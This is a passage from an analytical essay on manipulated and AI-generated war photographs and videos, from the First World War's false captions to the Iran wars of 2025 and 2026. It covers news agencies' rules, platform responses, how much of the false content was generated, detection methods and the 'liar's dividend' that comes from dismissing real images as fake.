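Agencies had forbidden such manipulation before these scandals, and afterwards they spelled out their rules and checked more. An article in The Conversation lists some current limits. AFP forbids staging and editing that gives a false picture of events. Getty Images lets photographers adjust colour a little and remove red eye or marks left by a dirty lens, but not make extreme changes to colour or light. The Associated Press will not distribute AI-generated images that it suspects of falsely depicting reality. If such an image is itself the news, the agency may use it with a clear label in the caption.

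The exception for dust shows why written limits need a way to check compliance. The exception is reasonable, but Hajj also used it as his excuse. An editor who sees only the finished picture may not be able to tell whether a speck or an object was removed, so the next safeguard is to ask for the original file. World Press Photo compares its finalists' entries with the files their cameras recorded. In 2015 Reuters reduced the room for alteration by telling its freelances to stop sending pictures they had processed from raw files, the unprocessed data from the sensor, and to send JPEGs saved by the camera instead. After the Hajj affair, Reuters had also begun working with Adobe and Canon on a record of edits that would stay inside the picture file. Later cameras took this idea further by signing their images.

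Checking original files is a practical way to establish provenance, but it depends on the agency's power over the photographer. Reuters could demand Hajj's files because he wanted to sell it more pictures. AFP had no such power over the Revolutionary Guards and could not dismiss anyone there.

Agencies therefore rely on warnings for pictures that come from governments, armies and companies. They mark the picture as a handout and name the supplier, and Reuters may also tell editors that it cannot verify the content, place or date. This passes part of the safety burden to each newspaper. Because the warning is in the caption, an editor can delete it as easily as editors once dropped the notice from Hurley's composites. Witty would go further and never publish handouts from a government or a company. He learned this from his own mistake at *Time* in 2011, when he gave two pages to a North Korean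 state photograph of Kim Jong Il's funeral procession. Someone had removed several people from the picture and added snow.

His rule would have kept all these official fakes out of print. It would also leave readers without pictures of events that only a government can photograph, which in wartime can include most of the front. Kitchener's ban on cameras had much the same effect in 1915.

If an agency distributes a bad picture, it sends its clients a withdrawal notice, or kill notice, telling them to stop using it. Most readers first heard of these notices in March 2024, after Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her children, partly to reassure the public about her health. Agencies distributed it, and people soon noticed oddities such as a break in her daughter's sleeve. Several agencies withdrew the picture that evening. The princess apologised the next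 day, saying that she did "occasionally experiment with editing".

The edits were the kind that many families make, and the picture showed real people. The agencies withdrew it anyway, because their rule concerns how a picture has been handled, and they don't have to prove that a change would mislead anyone. The Conversation sees the episode as a sign that the press already has the means to deal with manipulated images, and recommends spending more on journalists who know how to examine them. That is a fair reading, but the agencies had sent the picture round the world before they acted, even though it was a clumsy edit by an amateur.

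The palace declined to release the unedited photograph. AFP's head of news then said publicly that the palace was no longer a trusted source, which mattered because the palace depends on newspapers using its pictures. An anonymous account that posts a false battle picture has no reputation with AFP to lose, and a kill notice does not reach people who have already shared the picture.

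## Generated images in the wars of 2023 to 2026

On 15 June 2025, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted a video, made with an image generator, of shattered, smoking buildings. Text across the video labelled it as live pictures from Haifa, Israel. Israel had started bombing Iran two days earlier, and Iran was firing missiles back. The page called itself a news source, but the person posting was in the Philippines and had no contract with a news agency that could be cancelled over a fake.

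*AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, from Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, describes how Meta handled the video on Facebook. The video drew more than 700,000 views, and several commenters pointed out that it was AI-generated. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but Meta's automated system never ranked it high enough for human review. Another system queued it for outside fact-checkers the day it appeared, and none of them reviewed it. AFP had debunked what seems to be the same video on TikTok, but Meta did not apply that verdict to the Facebook copy.

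One of the users appealed to the Board, apparently without realising that the video was fake, since they complained that Meta allowed "terrorism acts". The Board selected the case on 18 November, according to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025). Meta's staff then examined the video and decided that it was too late for a label to be useful. Meta investigated the page only after the Board asked who ran it. It then disabled three administrators' accounts, which removed the page and the video. The Board published its decision on 10 March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), almost nine months after the post and ten days into another war with Iran.

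### Three fakes from the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The *Tehran Times*, a state-linked newspaper, posted two satellite pictures that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike. The AI Incident Database's *Tehran Times* dates the incident to the first day of the war. The post got more than 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026).

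DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image from February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. The picture shows an American naval base in Bahrain, not a radar in Qatar. The "after" picture was an AI-altered version of the same view. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* notes that it contains extra buildings, and that Google's detection tool found the company's SynthID watermark in it. Chopra (2026) reported the forgery for AFP on 9 March in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. Like Gardner at Gettysburg, the newspaper had published the evidence against its picture in the one beside it, but this time people compared the two within days.

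In another fake, the Burj Khalifa, a skyscraper in Dubai, collapses in a cloud of dust. Twenty hours after an X account posted it, an analyst named Tal Hagin complained that it had 10 million views and no Community Note. These notes are corrections that X's users write, and X displays one only when raters from different political camps agree that it helps. A note appeared a few hours later. By then the video had more than 12 million views, according to Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*

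The third fake came from a government. Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a child's bloodied backpack and linked it to the bombing of a girls' school in Minab that officials said killed more than 170 people. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, reports that the picture was AI-generated but the bombing was real, and that preliminary investigations suggest the United States was responsible. Chopra quotes a Reddit user who didn't mind the fake: "Likely AI edited, but the meaning is real."

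Several of these fakes concerned real attacks. Iran did damage the base in Bahrain. In June 2025 Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Tehran's Evin Prison. Forensic analysts later judged the video probably AI-generated, but the prison had been attacked. Appert's composites also misrepresented real killings. Exposing such a picture as fake doesn't refute the event, and people who already believe the event happened may see little reason to stop sharing the picture.

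### How many of the fakes are generated?

Nobody has a random sample of false war pictures. The available counts cover what fact-checkers or X users chose to correct, so they over-represent fakes that spread widely and fakes that someone could disprove.

The best count for the June 2025 war comes from the Israeli Internet Association, whose researchers classified 592 fact-checks from 50 organisations. The Jerusalem Post reports that more than 70 per cent of the false content used genuine material with the wrong time, place or framing, and that about a fifth came from AI tools. A video of a 2015 fire drill in China circulated as footage of an Iranian attack on Haifa's oil refineries. In *Ballistic Fakes*, a summary of the study, Ring, one of its researchers, calls AI the leading tool for making disinformation in that war but agrees that most of the material was real footage out of context.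 The sample is uneven, with 134 of the fact-checks coming from Misbar, a Jordanian organisation, and 58 from the two active Israeli groups. A fake that several organisations debunked may also be counted several times.

By 1 April, AFP had published more than 500 debunks about the 2026 war, and between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI. AFP is only one agency, but it works in many countries and languages. In *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare*, the Indian site The Quint reports that nearly half of the claims its fact-checkers examined in the first 26 days involved AI, but it doesn't give the number of claims. Its fact-checkers also handled many deepfakes of Indian ministers and officers, which may explain part of the difference. But they also noticed fewer old clips than in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

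The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, surveys its member fact-checkers every month. EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that 147 of 1,502 articles in June 2025 dealt with AI-generated content. In EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026), the figure for March was 338 of 1,690, or 20 per cent. That figure covers every topic, from elections to vaccines, so news stories would be wrong to report it as the share of war fakes made with AI. The network published 665 articles about the Iran war that month, of which at most 51 per cent could have dealt with AI-generated content.

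Two larger collections also cover all topics. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) gathered 943 claims from March, mostly in English, and used Google's Gemini model to sort them. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected about 152,000 X posts on which users had written notes between 2021 and January 2026. They sorted the posts using keywords and an AI model, then checked 600 by hand and agreed with 87 to 95 per cent of the labels, depending on the category. Much of their material predates 2025, so it is more useful for studying earlier years than the latest war.

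| Count | Period and subject | Made or altered with AI | Genuine, but old or wrongly described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli Internet Association, in The Jerusalem Post | June 2025, Israel–Iran war | About 20% | Over 70% |
| AFP, in Chopra | To 1 April 2026, Iran war | 20–25% | Not given |
| The Quint | First 26 days of the 2026 war | Nearly 50% | Not given |
| EDMO | March 2026, all topics | 20% | Not given |
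| ImageWhisperer | March 2026, all topics, including text | 33% | 35% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues, images | 2021 to January 2026, all topics | 16% | 60% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues, videos | 2021 to January 2026, all topics | 13% | 76% |

A fifth to a quarter is therefore a reasonable estimate for both Iran wars. AFP's figure for 2026 is barely higher than the Israeli association's for 2025, even though generators had improved, but the two used different methods. False captions, which required no skill even in 1917, probably still outnumber generated pictures. EDMO also describes the use of footage from war video games, such as a clip of an Israeli fighter being shot down, as a widespread trick, but gives no figure.

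Counting fakes understates the attention that generated ones get. Chrysidis and colleagues looked at the 1 per cent of posts with the most likes, reposts and replies each month. AI images were 1.56 times as common in that group as in the whole collection, and AI videos were 1.25 times as common. Wrongly captioned pictures were slightly less common there.

EDMO (2026) recorded a drop in the share in April and suggested two causes, a lack of new crises and OpenAI's closure of its video app, Sora. If the closure contributed, limiting generation still helped somewhat, but EDMO's data can't separate the two causes' effects.

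### The price of one fake

The time and money needed to make a fake had already fallen a lot before image generators existed. In the comparison below, the time for 2026 is based on a BBC Verify report that quotes the media researcher Timothy Graham, who says AI tools do in minutes what used to require professional video production. The other times and the sums of money are rough estimates based on the methods the forgers used.

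| | Castle's Vimy Ridge composite, 1917 | Hajj's smoke over Beirut, 2006 | A generated missile strike, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the forger needed first | Army permission and three battlefield negatives | His own photograph of the city after an air raid | A phone or computer |
| Work on the picture | Several days, by several people | Less than an hour | Minutes |
| Money | A specialist printer's labour and materials | A few hundred dollars for software | Nothing, or a monthly subscription |

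The labour needed to forge a photograph may have fallen by as large a proportion between 1917 and 2006 as it has since. For video, the fall since 2006 is much steeper, because a convincing film of a collapsing skyscraper would have needed a visual-effects team then.

Forgers also no longer need access to the war zone. Castle had to get to Vimy and Hajj had to be in Beirut, so an army or an agency knew who they were. The maker of the Haifa video needed no connection with Israel or a news organisation.

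Publishing has also become free, and can earn money. X shares advertising income with popular accounts, and the page that posted the Haifa video was eligible for Meta's Stars programme, through which pages earn money. *Iran war highlights dangers of AI-generated media* (2026) refers to roughly two dozen X accounts in ISD's research on posts about the war. Chopra reports that a network of accounts posting AI content about the war had collected more than a billion views. Castle's 1917 exhibition also made money, but his office first had to pay for the prints and the gallery.

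### Volume, variants and borrowed names

Hurley fought his superiors for permission to show six composites. Stuart Thompson (2026) reports in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* that The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos from the first two weeks of the 2026 war. They included explosions that never happened and protests by soldiers who do not exist. A newspaper can examine that many images and videos, but not before people share them.

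A forger can also generate another version of a picture at almost no cost. On 3 March an X account posted a fake of the same Qatari radar that looked quite different from the *Tehran Times* version. Sarah Thompson (2026) showed in *Fact Check* that it didn't match satellite images of the real installation. Anyone who had seen the first fake debunked would still have needed a separate check for this one, and software that looks for exact copies would not have linked the two. Still, copying seems to explain much of the spread of generated images. TechBriefly's *BBC Verify* (2026) describes a single generated clip of missiles hitting Tel Aviv that appeared in more than 300 posts and drew tens of millions of views.

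Many of the people who make these images are anonymous, and some use a trusted name. An X account posing as MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images, posted a picture of a burning refinery in Qatar with the company's watermark. DW found that the real company publishes only on Chinese platforms and had warned about impostors in February. The smoke plumes in the picture were all at nearly the same stage, as if someone had cloned them. Bloggers caught Hajj by noticing the same kind of repetition in his smoke. The composite of John Kerry and Jane Fonda also used a trusted name, in its case through a false Associated Press credit.

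Forgers made the refinery picture and the *Tehran Times* picture from real satellite views, but a picture generated from nothing has no original to compare it with. AFP traced the Haifa video to TikTok and found an earlier copy of the fake. There was no equivalent of Walski's two frames, such as a photograph of the undamaged street taken a moment earlier from the same spot, to show exactly what someone had added. An investigator therefore has to prove either that the scene contradicts the real place or that the file came from a generator.

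### How investigators check a picture now

Investigators usually begin with a reverse image search for earlier copies online, which quickly exposes recycled footage such as the fire drill in China. If the search finds nothing, they look for a road junction, a skyline or a row of windows that they can match to maps and satellite images. Once they know the place and the date, they can estimate the time of day from the direction and length of the shadows. Morris had tried this in Crimea without success. They can also look for the same explosion in other people's videos, compare satellite images from before and after it, and ask people who live nearby what they saw.

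Some generated images contain visible signs that they are fake. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes a TikTok video of a supposed strike on Iran in June 2025 in which a teddy bear was far too clean for the rubble around it, and firefighters stood motionless before vanishing. PolitiFact found that some 2026 pictures of captured American soldiers still had the logo of Google's Gemini in the corner. It also advises people to look for clips of about eight seconds, the longest that some video generators can make at once. These clues will help only until developers fix the faults and lift the limits, and a forger can already crop out a logo.

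Detection software hasn't kept up with image generators. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated. The most accurate got about 70 per cent right. A specialised detector called RINE recognised 75 per cent of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39 per cent of those from late 2025. The systems also flagged between 15 and 31 per cent of the real photographs as AI-generated. The Quint's fact-checkers say one of their tools, Deepfake-O-Meter, fails on videos of missile strikes and bombings, the ones they most need to check.

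Chatbots are no safer for checking images. EDMO's members found that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had mistaken pictures of a 2024 missile strike in Lebanon for a festival in Spain. Some Community Notes writers still link to chatbot answers as evidence. Of the 943 claims in ImageWhisperer's March collection, investigators debunked 465 mainly by checking the source and 145 mainly with AI detection tools.

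Verifying images is harder when little real footage gets out. In June 2025 Israel asked people not to share pictures of missile strike sites, and EDMO thinks the shortage may have helped false images spread. Iran restricted internet access, and information about major events there came largely from government and military sources. According to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, members of its network therefore worked out where videos had been filmed, for example by comparing Israeli army footage with Google Earth and satellite images. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, points out that misleading AI media can quickly fill the gap left by an internet blackout. In 2026 many satellite companies also limited public access to detailed images, to keep armies from using them to choose targets.

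These restrictions have military reasons, as Kitchener's ban on cameras did. But a modern restriction can do more damage, because anyone can fill the gap with fake images in minutes, and investigators lack the footage they would have used to disprove them.

Even plentiful genuine footage may not settle the important question. On 17 October 2023 an explosion struck the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital complex in Gaza City, and bystanders filmed the fire and the wounded. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes* reports that several newsrooms first cited Gaza's health ministry, which blamed an Israeli strike. Specialist teams then analysed the videos, and some reached conflicting conclusions. Corrections and editors' notes followed. Signed records could have confirmed when and where people filmed, but the dispute was about who had caused the explosion.

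### What the platforms tried

Meta removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm, or to interfere with political processes. It judged that the Haifa video did not qualify, and the Board agreed. The company relies on labels for content below that threshold. In 2025 it could automatically attach its basic AI label to still images whose files contained a generator's mark, but it relied on people posting videos to disclose that they had used AI. Meta's policy staff had to decide whether to apply a stronger label, meant for AI content likely to deceive people about an important matter, but they rarely saw such posts.

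Meta had activated its crisis procedure for the war, but this did not change the automated systems that chose which posts its staff would review. Its labels for manipulated media only warned people who were about to reshare a post and did not automatically make the post less visible. Some Board members wanted Meta to stop recommending labelled posts as well. The Board as a whole asked Meta to label posts far more often and to investigate the accounts behind deceptive posts earlier. The Haifa video finally came down because Meta removed the accounts behind it.

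X relies more on its users. Chrysidis and colleagues found that users propose the first note on an AI video a median of 11.3 hours after the post, compared with 9.1 hours for a wrongly captioned video. Readers see a note only after enough raters agree on it, and another study they cite found that only about 11.5 per cent of proposed notes are ever shown. Raters agree more often about AI videos, calling 81 per cent of the notes on them helpful, compared with 71 per cent for wrongly captioned ones. That may be because a note about AI makes a simpler claim than a note about context.

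The evidence on whether notes reduce harm is mixed, and it predates these wars. X's own tests during the pilot found that people who saw a note were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost the post. A later analysis of the full system found no significant fall in engagement, probably because the notes appeared too late. Both results can be right, because a note may change the behaviour of everyone who reads it and still have little effect on a video that already has 12 million views.

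Professional editors did not always do better. IWPR, an organisation that supports journalists in conflict zones, reports that major Israeli broadcasters aired old videos and AI-generated content during both Iran wars. In one case they presented flight simulator footage as real bombing in Iran. A broadcaster can show a fake to viewers who never use X and so would never see a Community Note.

On 3 March 2026 X tried to remove the financial motive for posting undisclosed AI-generated videos of armed conflict. Anyone who posts one loses their share of advertising income for 90 days (Free Malaysia Today, *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos*, 2026), and repeat offenders lose it permanently (BOOM, *X To Suspend Creators Posting AI War Videos Without Disclosure*). Announcing the rule, Nikita Bier, who runs product development at the company, said it was now "trivial" to make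 misleading content (404 Media, *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage*).

X's rule is a sensible use of a power that fact-checkers lack, but nobody seems to have measured its effect. Chopra reported on 1 April that AI fakes were still spreading on X, but without counts from before and after the rule, we can't tell whether it reduced them. The fall that EDMO recorded in April covers every topic and platform, so it doesn't show the rule's effect either.

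The rule could not have deterred the Iranian embassy, which was not posting for advertising money. It also applied only to AI-generated content, so an account that passed off the Chinese fire drill as an attack on Haifa would not have broken it.

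## Real war photographs dismissed as fake

A fake can still do harm after it is exposed, because viewers who feel cheated may refuse to believe the next picture, even if it is genuine. After the First World War, Germans who denied their army's killings could point to many exposed Allied lies. In March 2026, people who distrusted the Iranian government dismissed a real photograph of children's graves as AI-generated.

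### Old pictures, new captions

Arthur Ponsonby, a British member of Parliament who had opposed the First World War, devotes a chapter of *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928) to "faked photographs". Apart from a Russian film and a French drawing, all his examples are ordinary photographs that newspapers printed with false captions.

In June 1914 a Berlin newspaper printed a photograph of three cavalry officers holding cups they had won at an army steeplechase. In August 1915 the *Daily Mirror* printed the same picture and described the men as German cavalrymen loaded with looted gold and silver. *Le Monde Illustré* told readers that a Berlin crowd photographed in July 1914, before the war began, was celebrating the sinking of the liner *Lusitania*, which a German submarine torpedoed ten months after the picture was taken. *Le Miroir*, which later printed Castle's staged charge, used a picture of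 corpses from a 1905 pogrom in Russia as evidence of German crimes in Poland.

A Danish magazine printed a photograph of a German town that Russian troops had occupied, claiming it showed a French city after a German bombardment. Both sides sometimes used the same photographer's work. F. J. Mortimer published a series of sea pictures in 1912. In 1917 a British weekly passed off his picture of a ship sinking off the Scilly Isles in 1911 as one of a ship sunk by a U-boat, while German publications printed his pictures of British ships as scenes from the German navy. Ponsonby also mentions a Vienna firm that sold atrocity photographs with the headings left blank for either side to fill in.

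He thought a photograph deceived people more easily than a written lie because it didn't occur to anyone to question it. He exposed most of the false captions using earlier printings of the same pictures, which investigators now look for with a reverse image search. A reliable date and place would have disproved most of these captions, but would have been less useful against *War Illustrated*, which showed a German soldier bending over a fallen German comrade and described the first soldier as a ghoul robbing a Russian.

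In *The Last Great War* (2009), the historian Adrian Gregory calls Ponsonby's book itself a work of propaganda. He complains that Ponsonby believed American isolationists, British pacifists and even German sources, but assumed that British officials and newspapers were lying. He also finds that Ponsonby blamed the British press for inventing stories that had begun as rumours, urban myths or German propaganda.

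The chapter on photographs is open to the same criticism. Ponsonby refers readers to a collection by the German writer Ferdinand Avenarius for the originals, and most of the culprits are French or British. But he usually names the newspapers and gives dates, so a sceptic can look up the pictures. The chapter is therefore good evidence that editors used false captions, though it doesn't reliably show which country used them most.

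### How exposed lies helped to hide real killings

The most notorious story of the war was that Germany ran a factory for turning its dead soldiers into soap and fat. Clarke (2017) recounts in *100 years of Fake News* that the British government did not fully deny the story until 1925, when Sir Austen Chamberlain told Parliament that it had never had any foundation. That year *The New York Times* reported that John Charteris, who had also ruled on the Canadians' composites, had admitted at a private dinner to making the story up.

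The newspaper reported that Charteris said he had switched the captions on two captured photographs, one of dead horses being taken to be boiled down and one of dead soldiers being taken for burial. He denied saying this. A mistranslation may explain the story better, since the German word *Kadaver* normally means an animal's carcass.

German soldiers really had killed large numbers of civilians. The historians John Horne and Alan Kramer found that more than 5,000 civilians died and 129 towns were partly or completely destroyed between August and October 1914, according to 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the war. The soldiers wrongly believed that organised civilian snipers were attacking them. Critics of the study say that some of these civilians died in the fighting rather than in war crimes.

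Allied propagandists mixed reports of the real killings with invented atrocities, such as German soldiers cutting off Belgian children's hands. The Bryce Report, from an official British inquiry in 1915, endorsed even the most brutal stories. When Ponsonby and others exposed the inventions in the 1920s, they made it easier to dismiss the true reports as well.

Ponsonby's treatment of Leuven (Louvain), Belgium, shows how this could happen. The British Press Bureau had described the town as "no more than a heap of ashes". He replies that only about an eighth of it had suffered. The correction is fair, but he mentions the burning of Leuven only as an example of exaggeration, so a reader could easily conclude that nothing much had happened there. *The Times* objected that he had left out the Bryce Report. The German Foreign Ministry liked the book so much that it helped get it translated into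 French and German.

Still, exposing the false stories did not start the denial. In October 1914, 93 prominent German scientists, artists and writers signed an appeal insisting that German soldiers always behaved chivalrously. They signed out of patriotism, not because a photograph had been discredited. The exposures gave later deniers better arguments, but nobody measured how many people changed their minds as a result.

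The clearest evidence that these lies damaged the credibility of early Holocaust reports comes from Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. In August 1943 he advised against publicly endorsing reports that Germans were killing people in gas chambers. The reports reminded him of the corpse factory story, which he called a grotesque lie that had led people to brush aside true accounts of German crimes. Britain and the United States then dropped the reference to gas chambers from a declaration they were about to publish.

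So an exposed lie influenced at least one decision. But Cavendish-Bentinck also claimed in the same note that Poles, and Jews even more, exaggerated German atrocities, and his prejudice may have mattered as much as his memory of 1917. The Allies had already condemned the extermination of the Jews in December 1942, so the old lies had not prevented official belief altogether. The reports he doubted were mainly written and spoken testimony, so his doubt is better evidence about the effect of atrocity stories in general than about photographs.

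### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. A few days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Alimardani and Rigot report that opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately began calling it AI-generated.

The photograph was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot cite a check by the visual investigator Malachy Browne. IranWire, a news site run by Iranian journalists in exile, reached a similar judgment about pictures of the graves on 5 March. Its article *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?* (Eikdar, 2026) says they do not appear to be AI-generated. This carries some weight because IranWire is hostile to the Iranian government and spends much of the article attacking the government's account of the strike.

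Eikdar did doubt the official death toll. The pictures showed far fewer than a hundred graves, while the authorities said 168 people had died. But the number of visible graves couldn't confirm or disprove that figure. A photograph may show only part of a cemetery, and the government said only 99 of the dead had been fully identified, so some families were still waiting for DNA tests.

The picture's known origin did not make it more credible. Radio Zamaneh reprints a photograph of the graves from 2 March and credits it as an Iranian government department's handout, distributed by Reuters. Anyone who traced it back would have found that it came from one of the warring governments, the sort of supplier whose pictures Witty would refuse to publish.

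That government had also used fakes. According to Eikdar, the news agencies Fars and Tasnim, both tied to the Revolutionary Guards, illustrated the strike with AI-generated images on the first day. Alimardani told PolitiFact that people who denied the bombing could now cite those exposed fakes to support their denial.

Sympathisers abroad also shared an AI-generated picture of parents leaning over body bags, which spread widely and was posted by a member of Parliament. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that several of the shrouds carried the same portrait and that some of the mourners had impossible limbs. The earliest account it could find said that it had shared the picture "symbolically", to reflect the scale of the tragedy. Someone who had just learned that this burial scene was fake might well have assumed that the real graves were fake too.

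Other people dismissed the evidence without mentioning AI. A post on X claimed that a video of crowds outside the ruined school came from a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and Grok also linked the video to that attack. DW found that the video was genuine and that footage from Peshawar looked entirely different. Guardian Nigeria's *What we know about the deadly strike on a primary school* reports that some users accused the Iranian authorities of staging the tragedy.

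Signed records from the cameras at Minab could have shown that the pictures were taken with a camera in 2026, rather than AI-generated or taken in 2014. Who was responsible would still have been unclear, as with the hospital explosion in Gaza.

Journalists did most of the technical checking, but they relied on material from Minab. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the heaviest burden fell on the victims, who had to prove that their deaths and grief were real. Parents in Minab are still telling their children's stories, which the government uses as propaganda and its opponents deny.

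### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018 for the benefit liars get from calling genuine evidence fake. They expected this benefit to grow as the public learned about deepfakes. Warnings about fakes can also help liars, because people who hear that convincing fakes are possible become a little more willing to accept forgery as an excuse.

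The war with Iran produced a prominent example. In March 2026, President Donald Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, correctly warned that footage of an American aircraft carrier on fire was fake. Four months later, Fox News asked Trump about a letter from Democrats calling for the release of the military's investigation into the Minab strike. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* that he suggested photographs of American munitions at the school were AI. He also said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

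Zhang points to photographs and videos of American Tomahawk missiles and their fragments, and reports that the military's investigators thought the United States was probably responsible. Trump offered no forensic analysis. He did not need to convince anyone that a particular picture was false, because he would benefit just as much if people gave up trying to find out.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician from either a written report or a video. The researchers invented several responses from the politician and varied them at random. In some, the politician called the story misinformation and stressed how hard it is to know what is true. In others, the politician blamed opponents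 for the story to rally supporters. The researchers compared these denials with other responses, including an apology and silence.

Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician among supporters and opponents alike when used against written reports, and they worked better than apologising or saying nothing. But they largely failed against video. The false denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

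The result for video fits Rini's view that recordings act as a check on what people say. But the researchers worked before anyone with a phone could generate a convincing video, and the protection they found may have weakened since. They also tested domestic political scandals, not wars. An American who watches a senator make an offensive remark usually knows what the senator looks and sounds like. Hardly anyone outside Minab could recognise the school, and many of those who saw images of the graves had already taken a side in the war.

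### A misspelled blanket

Saeed Ismail had to leave northern Gaza at 22 and went online to raise money to feed his family. Alimardani and Rigot describe how users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Image generators are known for producing garbled text.

The blanket was real. Manufacturers often decorate cheap textiles with unproofread English for buyers who don't mind the spelling. Ismail spent hours defending his existence against an accusation that took only a glance at a picture to make.

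The people who dismissed these photographs as fake may have been sincere. Fact-checkers tell the public to look for odd lettering, and donors have good reason to worry about invented victims. But the fact-checkers' advice produces false alarms, which are more likely when everyday objects in a photograph look strange to the viewer. Chrysidis and colleagues found that detection software has the same weakness.

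Chatbots have also led people to dismiss real photographs. In 2025 newspapers around the world printed Abdel Kareem Hana's photograph of a girl in Gaza pleading for food. Some people wrongly claimed that it showed refugees in Iraq in 2014, and Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, traces that claim to answers from Grok. People dismissed the picture even though it came from a named photographer and a major agency, the Associated Press, and so had better provenance than almost anything a displaced person could post.

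### Cheap forgery or old distrust?

Much of this doubt has little to do with image generators. Alimardani and Rigot write that in June 2025 some Iranians did not believe Israeli and American strikes were killing civilians. After decades of official lies, they assumed their government was inventing or inflating the deaths, until they saw the results for themselves. They also distrusted Israel's warnings to leave areas it was about to bomb, and this distrust put them in greater danger. Fake emergency alerts made with AI added to the confusion, but the distrust predated them.

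Viewers who distrust the source of a video may wrongly conclude that the footage is fake. A video from Gaza in May 2025 showed people cheering as they queued at an aid site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which the United States and Israel backed. Many viewers called it AI-generated, but Farid examined it and found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot think the viewers were right to distrust the foundation, because it was using real footage to suggest that Palestinians welcomed it.

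Other cases are harder to explain without easy forgery. In April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. The altered photograph then circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The analyst Tal Hagin found the original, but the altered version kept spreading. A retoucher in 1917 could also have painted in a leg, but this would not have discredited anyone, because readers then did not expect machines to generate pictures of wounded men and make mistakes with their limbs.

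Ismail's case also suggests that distrust of governments doesn't fully explain why people dismiss real photographs as fake. He was a private citizen with no history of deceiving anyone. His accusers could suspect him only because they knew a stranger could now make a convincing picture of a hungry young man for free.

The experiments by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno support this too. Denials worked less well against video than against text, perhaps because participants thought video was hard to fake. If people accepted denials only because they distrusted the media, denials should have worked about equally well against both. Video is also more vivid than text, which could account for some of the difference.

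Which pictures people want to reject probably depends largely on old distrust, and cheap forgery gives them a reason that fits any picture. The 93 Germans of 1914 had to claim that the enemy was bearing false witness. Someone who calls a picture AI-generated doesn't have to name a liar, find an earlier copy or explain who gained from the deception. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that during the 2026 war, real images were wrongly flagged as fake and fake ones passed as real.

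### When witnesses must supply the proof

If people believe only pictures that come with proof of origin, whoever takes a picture has to do the work and bear the risk of providing that proof, and may not be able to do either.

In January 2026 the Iranian government violently suppressed protests. Contacts inside the country sent WITNESS several photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz. The photographs showed only the ground, because anyone who raised a phone higher risked being seen. A woman in Tehran, whom Alimardani and Rigot call Shahla, watched cleaning crews wash protesters' blood off the streets and took no pictures. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had footage of the protests.

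A sceptic would reject a picture of a patch of pavement because it lacks context. A guard would also want the details that would satisfy the sceptic, such as the street, the exact time and the phone's owner. Rodchenko blacked out the faces in his own album because it was dangerous to possess, and an Iranian with a well-documented photograph had as much reason to delete it.

The lack of pictures made it easier to pass off a fake. In April Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator, posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and claimed that it showed the January killings. Journalists debunked it. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the fake helped the Iranian government, which could use it to cast doubt on every record of the massacres, including photographs that people had risked arrest to take.

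Supporters of provenance reply that better tools can protect witnesses. ProofMode and Tella, two apps that Alimardani and Rigot recommend, let a witness record evidence, encrypt it and control the identifying data attached to it. Messaging apps such as Briar pass files directly between devices, which helps when a government cuts off the internet. Archives can then keep copies in several places, so nobody can destroy the record by seizing one phone or attacking one server. King's work on Soviet photographs also depended on scattered copies, though they had been scattered by accident.

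A witness could avoid some of the danger by proving that a file had not changed since a certain date without publishing her name. But encryption helps less if a guard can force her to unlock the phone, and the app itself may arouse suspicion. If she withholds her identity and location, viewers have less to check, and an organisation that knows her has to vouch for her. The burden then moves to groups such as WITNESS, which a hostile government can accuse of working for foreigners.

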